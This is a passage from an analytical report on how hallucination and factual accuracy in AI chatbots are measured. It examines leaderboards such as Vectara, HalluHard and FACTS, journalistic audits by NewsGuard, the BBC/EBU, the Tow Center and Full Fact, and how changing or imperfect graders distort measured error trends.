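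Vectara's leaderboard also ranked models differently from the human annotators of FaithBench. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, it put 16 in the opposite order. A random ranking would reverse about 22. This comparison is harsh, because FaithBench consists of articles on which automatic graders, including HHEM, had often disagreed. But a grader of this quality can't establish which of two models is better when they differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. A large fall, such as Anthropic's from 17.4% to 4.2%, is much harder to attribute to the grader alone.

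Tamber and colleagues propose a replacement called FaithJudge. It shows a language model several summaries of the same article with the annotators' comments, then asks it to judge a new summary. This reduces the reversed pairs from 16 to 6, but people have to annotate summaries of every article first, which would be expensive for 7,700 articles.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it ends its announcement of the harder test by promoting both. High error rates help sell such products. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, also ranked fifth on the original leaderboard. But the company's researchers published the evidence against its grader. Outsiders could inspect the original articles and summaries, whereas Vectara keeps the new articles private. This protects them from contamination but makes it harder for others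 to check the grader's decisions.

### Citations and follow-up questions

HalluHard tests whether a model's sources support its claims over several rounds of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every prompt outside programming includes a request for citations next to the claims they support.

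For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues sample 100 conversations per subject and five claims from each answer, giving up to 1,500 claims. The grader searches for the cited source and, unlike SAFE, can open the full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the grader looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and a response containing even one counts as a hallucination.

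| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming (share of responses) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
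| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

These rates are far higher than those on other tests, but they include more than false claims. The grader fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, or if the citation has the wrong year. A true statement with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites the right paper for SimpleQA but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper required answers that don't change over time. Without search, the models also have to cite from memory, which many users would never ask of them.

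Search mostly solved the problem of sources that don't exist or don't match the citation. On the research questions, these failures fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Unsupported content remained more common, falling from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Claude's larger improvement may come partly from citing more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cites easier sources may therefore score better without reading any source more carefully.

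The grader agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about support. This check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, so the grader's accuracy in law and medicine is less certain.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, which can explain only part of the increase. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they tend to ask for more detail. One could separate the two causes by replacing the model's first answer with a corrected one and asking the same follow-up question again. In programming,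 the rate fell over the conversation as the questions narrowed from building something to fixing a particular function.

The follow-up questions also differ between models because they depend on each model's previous answer, so two models get the same questions only in the first round.

Fan and colleagues added 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as little-known artworks and research papers that don't exist. Models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented things and to give false answers about the real but obscure ones. Their training data may contain enough about an obscure painting for them to attempt an answer. A test made only of invented things, which are easier to write questions about, would make models look more cautious than they are.

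### The FACTS suite

FACTS Parametric, Google's closed-book question set, belongs to a larger suite. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the suite has four parts:

- Grounding: long answers based only on a document of up to 32,000 tokens
- Multimodal: questions about images
- Parametric: closed-book factual questions
- Search: questions that usually take several steps to answer, with the same search engine for every model

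The overall FACTS Score is the average accuracy on the four parts. Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, runs the tests and keeps about half of the image, closed-book and search questions private. The launch results included these models:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
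| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 41.8% | 43.2% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 65.0% | 46.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's overall average is almost seven points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its score for keeping to a document is five points lower, a difference larger than the margins of error.

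Using accuracy as the main measure ranks cautious models lower. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 16.9% and Gemini 3 Pro on 4.4%. When they did answer, Claude was wrong 11.8% of the time and Gemini 12.4%, so they were about equally reliable, but their accuracy differs by more than ten points. The choice of measure also affects the image results, where an answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 because it covered more of the facts, but it also contradicted them more often, in 43% of its answers compared with 35%. Both figures may be too high, because human annotators confirmed only 63% of the contradictions the grader reported.

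### A leaderboard run by a competitor

Google wrote the questions, chose the scoring rules and owns the platform that runs the tests. Gemini models also do some of the grading. For the closed-book questions, Google tried grading with a panel of models from three companies and got the same ranking as with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Favoritism is also difficult when the grader only compares a short answer with a known one.

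Google also used Gemini models to select the search questions. It removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching and, for one group of questions, those that Gemini could answer with search. Removing these questions puts Gemini models of that generation at a disadvantage against rivals. It also makes their successor, Gemini 3 Pro, look better by comparison, so its 20-point gain on Search may be somewhat inflated.

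Bias in the choice of questions is harder to check for. The closed-book questions reflect what many users want to know, and some of the search questions come from Google's database of facts. If Google trains Gemini with the same users and sources in mind, Gemini will have an advantage that changing the grader would not remove. Outsiders also have to trust that the people who train Gemini never see the private questions.

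A rival's first place on Google's leaderboard is only limited evidence that the leaderboard is fair. It shows that any bias toward Google is smaller than the rival's real advantage, but that bias may still be large enough to distort the lower rankings. At launch there wasn't even this evidence, because a Gemini model led in each of the four parts. Better evidence is that Google published detailed results that don't favor it. Its abstention rates show Claude to be as reliable as Gemini on attempted search questions, and its grounding scores show its own new model doing worse than the old one.

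### Which companies improved

The HalluHard paper and the launch results of FACTS and Vectara's harder test include no models released after 2025, so they can't show whether the large gains on AA-Omniscience in 2026 extended to summaries and citations. For 2025, they overlap enough to allow a few comparisons.

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. From o3 to GPT-5, the hallucination rate on Vectara's original articles fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, accuracy on FACTS Grounding rose from 36% to 70%, and wrong answers on FACTS Search fell from 19% to about 15% of attempts. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 by 9 to 13 points in all four subjects. OpenAI had claimed at most a slight improvement on ordinary ChatGPT prompts.

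GPT-5.1 is an exception to this trend, scoring lower than GPT-5 on every part of FACTS. This result agrees with OpenAI's own production tests but not with AA-Omniscience. A different reasoning setting could explain some of the drop on FACTS. On HalluHard's legal questions, switching reasoning off raised GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 33.5% to 46.4%, about the same as GPT-5's rate with reasoning on.

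Whether Google's models became more truthful depends on the task. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro and made far better use of search, with wrong answers falling from 27% to 12% of attempts. But it did worse on the FACTS test of keeping to a document, and its hallucination rate on Vectara's new articles was 13.6%, about four times that of Google's much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. FACTS and Vectara use different graders, and their results together suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was not Google's most faithful summarizer, even though it recalled the most facts.

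Anthropic's progress in 2025 is harder to establish because HalluHard includes only one generation of Claude models. On FACTS, Claude Opus 4.5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.1 on keeping to documents. It also answered more of the search questions correctly, but only because it attempted more of them. It got 11.8% of its attempts wrong, compared with 11.1% for Opus 4.1.

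## Checks of the chatbots the public uses

Most of the tests described so far send questions to a model through a developer's interface, with settings the tester chose. People who open ChatGPT or Copilot get a finished product with its own search tool, standing instructions and safety rules. Since 2024, journalists and fact-checkers have tested these products by typing in questions and judging the answers themselves. The best-known audit concluded that chatbots had become much less reliable within a year, while another found that they had improved within six months.

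### NewsGuard's false claims monitor

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogs false claims spreading online, tests chatbots for its *AI False Claims Monitor*. In each round, analysts take ten of these claims and write three prompts about each, so every chatbot gets 30 prompts. One prompt asks a neutral question, one assumes that the claim is true and asks for details, and one is written as if by a "malign actor" who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation. The analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the false claim counts as misinformation even if it also urges caution.

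NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim they were tested on in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about the news now search the web for an answer, and sometimes they rely on a propaganda site.

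NewsGuard (2025) also found that the chatbots refuted the false claim in 65% of responses, up from 51% a year earlier. The combined fail rate, which counts both false claims and non-responses, therefore fell from 49% to 35%, even though the chatbots repeated false claims more often.

### How much of the rise fewer refusals could explain

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found that in August 2024, 18 of every 100 responses repeated the false claim, 31 gave no answer and 51 refuted it. The chatbots were wrong in 18 of the 69 responses that gave an answer, or 26%. If they had answered the other 31 prompts with the same error rate, they would have repeated about 8 more false claims, for a total of 26 in every 100 responses. On this assumption, the end of refusals explains a little under half of the 17-point rise in the rate of repeated false claims.

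The drop in refusals could also explain the whole rise in false claims, if the chatbots would have got 17 of the 31 declined prompts wrong. That error rate, 55%, is twice their rate on the prompts they answered, but it is possible because they may have declined mainly when they had little reliable information. However, answering more questions doesn't necessarily produce more falsehoods. In NewsGuard's September 2024 edition, refusals had fallen to 20% and refutations had risen by the same amount, while the rate of false claims was still 18%.

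The choice of months to compare affects the result more than the refusals do. In the monitor's first round, in July 2024, 90 of 300 responses (30%) repeated a false claim (NewsGuard, 2024). A year later the rate was 20%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The rate therefore fell by a third from one July to the next, but it almost doubled from one August to the next. The table also includes NewsGuard's October 2024 edition and the June 2025 results, which Talbot and Olson (2025) reported in *AI False Claims Monitor*.

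| Round | Products | Repeated the claim | No answer | Refuted the claim | False claims as a share of responses that gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 10 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
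| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

On average, false claims appeared in 23% of all responses in the four 2024 rounds and 28% in the three 2025 rounds. Among responses that gave an answer, the share was 31% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. The chatbots almost stopped declining to answer, but these rounds show no clear change in how often they are wrong when they do answer.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting false claims in slightly more than 28% of responses from eleven chatbots. The company now runs the monitor every quarter and still uses ten claims per round. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announces another round held that month but does not give the rate.

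### Ten claims a month

The rates vary a lot from month to month because each round tests ten claims from that month's news. The combined fail rate was 24% in NewsGuard's May 2025 edition, which tested claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It rose to 40% in June and fell back to 25% in July. Talbot and Olson attribute the June result to fast-moving events such as the war between Israel and Iran, when false reports spread before anyone had checked them. NewsGuard suggests that July was better partly because it was a quieter month.

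A single false claim can noticeably raise the overall rate of false responses. In June 2025, six of the eleven chatbots confirmed that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran, a false story that *The Telegraph* and other newspapers had helped to spread. If six chatbots repeat a false claim in response to all three of its prompts, they add 18 false responses to a round of 330, raising the overall rate by more than five percentage points. The 330 responses are far from independent, so the usual margin of error for a sample of that size would be much too small.

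Each chatbot's rate is based on only 30 responses. In August 2025 Euronews (2025) reported false-response rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Pi, a chatbot from Inflection AI. Claude's rate had not changed in a year, while Gemini's had risen from 7%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Gemini's rise, from two false responses to five, could be due to chance, but Perplexity's, from zero to 14 (about 47%), is much harder to explain that way. The average counts all chatbots equally, so Pi affects it as much as ChatGPT does, although far more people use ChatGPT.

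Critics also object to the prompts. A third of them come from someone trying to get misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading the chatbot's safety rules. A chatbot that complies has failed at something important, but it hasn't misled someone who wanted the truth. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that such users exist and that testing for them is "a feature, not a bug". That justifies including these prompts, but not giving them a third of the weight in a figure that many people will read as the chance of getting a false answer. The rate for neutral questions alone would be closer to that chance but still too high, because every question concerns a falsehood in circulation.

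Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, checked a related NewsGuard report from March 2025, in which chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The researchers put 13 prompts, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported disinformation. The researchers criticize NewsGuard's report for not publishing its full prompts and coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting responses that flagged a claim as disinformation.

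Differences between the two tests could plausibly explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues tested four products instead of ten, and three of their prompts concerned claims that reputable media had already widely debunked. They also ran their test in late April, and NewsGuard argues that chatbots do better weeks after a claim has spread, because by then they can find fact checks. The comparison mainly shows how much the choice of prompts, products and coding rules can change the measured rate, even when both teams study the same propaganda network in the same spring.

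NewsGuard tested chatbots again with the American broadcaster NPR in July 2026, this time without the malign prompts. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They put the 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most. About three quarters of the responses debunked the claim, which required correcting it at the start, analyzing it accurately and reaching the right conclusion.

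That is the same share as in the monitor's July 2025 round, but it doesn't mean that chatbots went a year without changing. The questions were friendlier and some of the claims were months old, which should have made the test easier, but the standard for counting an answer as a debunk may have been stricter. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. NPR partly avoids this objection because it also ran the questions through search engines, and chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. So even if people rarely ask such questions, those who do are probably better off using a chatbot than reading search results.

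### The BBC and European Broadcasting Union studies

The BBC checked answers about the news for a wider range of problems. Its first study, published in February 2025, covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It ran the second with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four products, in 14 languages, in late May and early June 2025. The questions were based on ones audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

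Journalists from the broadcasters judged 2,709 responses on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing, and context. For each criterion, they rated a response as having no issues, some issues, or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses.

Sourcing problems contributed most to this figure, although many news reports presented it as an error rate. The journalists found significant sourcing problems, such as missing sources or sources that didn't support the claim, in 31% of responses, and significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, in 20%. Gemini also raised the total, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because of its sources. The other three products ranged from 30% to 37%. All four had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their responses.

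The instructions may have made sourcing harder. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, a request few users would make. It suited the study because the broadcasters wanted to know how chatbots treat their reporting. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they worry about losing readers to chatbots and call in the same document for more control over how AI companies use their content.

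There are no earlier international results to compare with, so the EBU compares only the BBC's own responses, 362 from December 2024 and 237 from the second round. The 95% margins in the table are calculated as if every response were independent. Since four products answered each question, the true margins are probably wider.

| Significant issues in BBC responses | First round | Second round | Change in percentage points |
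|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | −14 (± 8) |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | −6 (± 7) |
| Context | 22% | 13% | −9 (± 6) |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | −9 (± 4) |

The answers improved overall, but the improvement in factual accuracy could be due to chance. It came mainly from Gemini, whose share of answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Copilot also improved, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT's lack of improvement is unsurprising, because it ran on GPT-4o in both rounds.

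The BBC also used the Enterprise version of ChatGPT and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in December 2024, but the free versions in 2025. If free versions are worse, the comparison understates the progress. The questions differed too, and results can vary widely from one question to another. In the EBU's study, 47% of the responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

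Refusals also fell in the BBC's tests, from 13 in the first round to one in the second. Twelve of the 13 came from Gemini, the product whose accuracy then improved most. The EBU cites NewsGuard's figures as a warning that chatbots make more errors when they answer everything, but its own comparison doesn't show this. Refusals were rare in the BBC's test from the start, so answering those questions too could add fewer errors.

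ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was Pope, weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had been elected. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Such mistakes were among the most common, so asking the same news questions a year later wouldn't be a fair test of whether a chatbot had improved. Old questions become easier even if the chatbot stays the same, because by then the web is full of pages about Pope Leo and the number of victims of an earthquake has settled. EBU (2025) has expressed interest in continuing the research on a rolling basis, which would require new questions of similar difficulty each time.

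### Citation and health tests without a repeat

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested the narrower skill of identifying a news excerpt's source. In February, researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

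The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and never declined to answer, though it signaled doubt 15 times. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more questions right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined less often. The BBC's switch to free versions therefore did not necessarily make its second round look worse.

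These figures describe how well eight products matched quotations to articles in one month. The Tow Center ran each query once and notes that the same prompts would probably produce different output another time. It also acknowledges that the task may not reflect typical use. Some publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, although a tool that couldn't reach an article could still have told the user that.

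Later results on citations look much better. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with search cited a wrong or nonexistent source for only 6% to 7% of claims on research questions, whereas 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations in the Tow Center test led to error pages. The difference may not reflect progress over 2025, because HalluHard let the models choose what to cite, while the Tow Center asked for one particular article each time. The center published its data, so anyone could test current products on the same 200 excerpts to see whether citations have improved.

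BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) summarizes a similar snapshot for health questions, in which researchers rated half of the answers from five chatbots as "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. That figure isn't comparable with the EBU's 45% or the Tow Center's 60%, because an incomplete answer about a medicine, a badly sourced answer about a tariff and a wrong headline are different failures, and each team drew its own line between acceptable and unacceptable.

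### Full Fact's daily questions

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series that is better suited to measuring change. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, is the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. For ten weeks, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. For the first report, its staff annotated repeated responses to 22 of them by hand. The questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and the staff scored the responses on five criteria:

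- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across phrasings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation

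Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their most consequential weakness was that they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, including on matters that affect people's rights and entitlements. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so someone in Scotland could be given a rule that applies in England but not in Scotland.

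By repeating its questions, Full Fact also found a handful of cases in which a model's answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to another. One model entirely stopped giving a coherent answer it had given earlier. A tester who asks each question once, as the Tow Center did, records only that day's answer.

Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks yields about 1,540 responses per chatbot. This is plenty for studying those questions, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong in general. If a chatbot always gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong, the 1,540 responses provide no more information about other questions than 22 would, and a measured error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

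Keeping the questions the same does, however, make it easier to track change. If a chatbot answers a question correctly for six weeks and wrongly from then on, either the product or the facts have changed, and Full Fact can tell which by checking its benchmark answer. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. Similar attempts have been small. For instance, a researcher at the health policy organization KFF asked three chatbots about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. Two of the three products were renamed between the first round and the last.

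Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, which lets others check its judgments but also lets companies fix their chatbots' answers to just those questions. A repeat of the test would then overstate the improvement, as it would if the models had memorized the answers. Companies have responded to reported failures in this way. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its responses. But publication doesn't always lead to corrections, and in a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims and fake images both before and after it published articles about them.

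### Court filings with invented citations

Court records show some of what happens when people rely on chatbot output outside an audit. Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted documents citing judgments that a chatbot had invented. By mid-2026, a public tracker listed about 1,600 such cases.

The number is alarming, and it proves that the problem didn't end with the early chatbots. But it can't show how often chatbots invent citations, or whether they do it more than before. The number of cases that enter such a list in a year is roughly

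AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share the filer fails to catch × share somebody notices and records.

Only the second factor concerns the model's truthfulness. Suppose people prepare one million filings with AI in one year, and 1% of the drafts contain an invented citation. If filers miss a tenth of these errors and half of the missed ones become known, the list grows by 500 cases. The next year, people prepare four million such filings and the chatbots invent citations half as often. If nothing else changes, the list grows by 1,000 cases, twice as many as the year before.

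The other factors change too. Judges and opposing lawyers who have read about invented citations are more likely to look for them, which raises the count, though lawyers who have read about the penalties may check more carefully, which lowers it. A running total can only go up, so a rise isn't evidence that anything is getting worse.

A random sample would be more informative. Researchers could draw a few thousand filings from each year, look up every citation and report the share that don't exist. That would show whether courts face more invented citations than before, even if researchers didn't know who used AI. To learn about the chatbots themselves, they would also need the number of AI-assisted filings and the lawyers' uncorrected drafts. Hardly anyone outside the law firms and AI companies has those.

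### What a real product adds to the evidence

Testing the product itself can reveal failures that a closed-book test can't. A model that can name the Pope in a closed-book test may still give a wrong answer in the product because the product found an old page or didn't search. Human judges also notice problems that many automatic graders would miss. In the EBU study, Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that "a vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article as its source. The BBC's journalist saw that the article dated from 2006, but a grader that only compares claims with their sources would have passed the statement because the article did support it.

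Checking answers this closely takes a lot of work, which is why the audits use so few questions. NewsGuard tests ten claims, the EBU asks 30 core questions and Full Fact asks 22. Audits this small might detect an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which halved the share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but they would miss most of the smaller improvements between releases.

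Companies also update their chatbots without notice, so auditors can't keep the product the same between rounds, and auditors often can't say which version they tested. For Copilot and Perplexity, the EBU could record only that it had used the default, with no options available. In January and May 2026, NewsGuard gave a version number for only one of the eleven products it tested, ChatGPT. If Gemini or Claude does better in the next round, readers won't be able to tell from the list of products whether a new model caused the improvement.

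## When the grader or the product changes between measurements

A chatbot's measured error rate can change because its maker updated the product, or because the tester switched to a different grader. Both happen often, and either can create or hide a trend even when the questions stay the same.

### How a new grader can hide an improvement

Two properties of a grader determine how far its results differ from the truth. Its sensitivity is the share of false answers that it marks as false, and its specificity is the share of true answers that it marks as true. If the true error rate is p, the rate that the tester observes is

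observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the errors the grader catches, and the second is false alarms. The table applies the formula to a model that improves while the tester changes graders.

| | Old model, old grader | New model, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 97% | 95% |
| Errors caught, as a share of all answers | 4.00% | 2.85% |
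| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 2.85% | 4.85% |
| Observed error rate | 6.85% | 7.70% |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors, but its observed error rate is higher. The new grader catches far more of the errors, but it also raises more false alarms, which have a larger effect on the observed rate because nearly all the answers are true. If the tester had kept the old grader, the observed rate would have fallen to 5.31%, a drop of 22% instead of 40%.

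Even a model that made no errors would have a measured error rate of 3% with the old grader and 5% with the new one. As models improve, the measured rate therefore depends increasingly on the grader's false alarms. OpenAI's error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, under 1% of claims, imply that its grader raises very few false alarms, but they don't show how many errors it misses. If the grader caught only half of the errors, the true rate could be twice the published one.

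Anyone who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives 5% and 3% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect tests. The tester has to estimate the two properties by having people check a sample of answers, and the margin of error must reflect the size of that sample. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 checked answers give a range ten percentage points wide, which is far too wide to distinguish 5% from 3%. To know the old model's corrected rate to within half a point, people would have to check nearly 7,000 true answers to estimate the specificity alone.

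### The grader change of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the grader for AA-Omniscience from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It also switched two other tests to Luna, which GPT-4o and a Qwen model had previously graded. Artificial Analysis wanted a single, more capable model for all three tests, and chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment. Luna was the third grader for AA-Omniscience in nine months. The company had replaced the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash, after Google deprecated it.

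Scores on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking, rose slightly. Most models moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. The announcement gives no separate figures for AA-Omniscience, and the Index is weak evidence about it because accuracy on that test made up only 8% of the Index at the time and one minus the hallucination rate another 4%. If the new grader had raised a model's accuracy by five points and left its hallucination rate unchanged, the Index would have moved by only 0.4 points. The same release updated the tasks and grading of another test, so Luna wasn't responsible for the whole change in the Index.

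Artificial Analysis applied the update to every model's published results, so the ranking on its site used the same grader for all models. Older publications still contain results from the previous grader. Someone who compares GPT-5.5's hallucination rate from an article about its launch with GPT-6 Astra's from the September results is therefore comparing results from two different graders.

When a grader changes, testers who saved the models' answers can make the scores comparable again by having the new grader mark those answers, even if the models are no longer available. Publishing both sets of marks would show how much the change of grader alone affected the scores. Artificial Analysis regraded every model in November, when CritPt's developers improved the grading of their physics test. Testers can also avoid being forced to change graders by using one with downloadable weights, which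 no company can withdraw. For a similar reason, Artificial Analysis chose an open Qwen model to play the customer in one of its older tests.

### How well graders agree with people

Graders are very reliable on simple questions with a known answer. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators gave the same mark to 99% of answers to such questions, and graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed on almost 98%. In one disagreement, GPT-5-mini treated an answer containing the phrase "I don't know" as an abstention, while the annotators marked it wrong.

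Agreement is lower on harder material. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of obscure knowledge, three annotators checked GPT-5.6 Sol's marks for four leading models and agreed with 90% to 93% of those marks. Sol's marks produced the same ranking as the annotators', but Sol's scores were higher for every model, by 1.4 points on average.

A grader's measured accuracy in judging whether a source supports a claim also depends on which person's labels it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three graders agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. The annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the claims they both labeled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the more lenient annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. For summaries, *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports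 that the best grader disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest on up to 29%.

A 10% disagreement between the grader and people is larger than many of the error rates that companies now report. Its effect on a trend depends on how much of it comes from missed errors and how much from false alarms, which a single agreement figure doesn't show. If 3% of a model's answers are false, a grader that marks every answer as true will agree with people 97% of the time without catching a single false answer.

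Agreement can also look better than it is if researchers measure it on the examples they used to write the grader's instructions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to refine its grading prompt on 540 examples and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.56 on those examples but 0.35 on 108 new ones. A Kimi model given the same task stayed at 0.71.

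Human graders make mistakes too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that annotators reading medical answers for the first time missed major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined two older sets of human-labeled summaries. When a GPT and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the original label, new human reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one set and 87% in the other.

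These mistakes carry over into the correction formula. If a grader finds a real error that the annotator missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm, and the grader's specificity looks worse than it is. A tester who replaces human annotators with a more thorough grader may also report more errors simply because the grader misses fewer.

### Graders that favor some models

Since August, an OpenAI model has graded all the models on AA-Omniscience, including OpenAI's own. Several studies have looked for graders that favor models from their own family. Such favoritism is hard to measure because a grader may give its own family higher scores when that family's answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing the grader's scores with reference judgments of the same answers.

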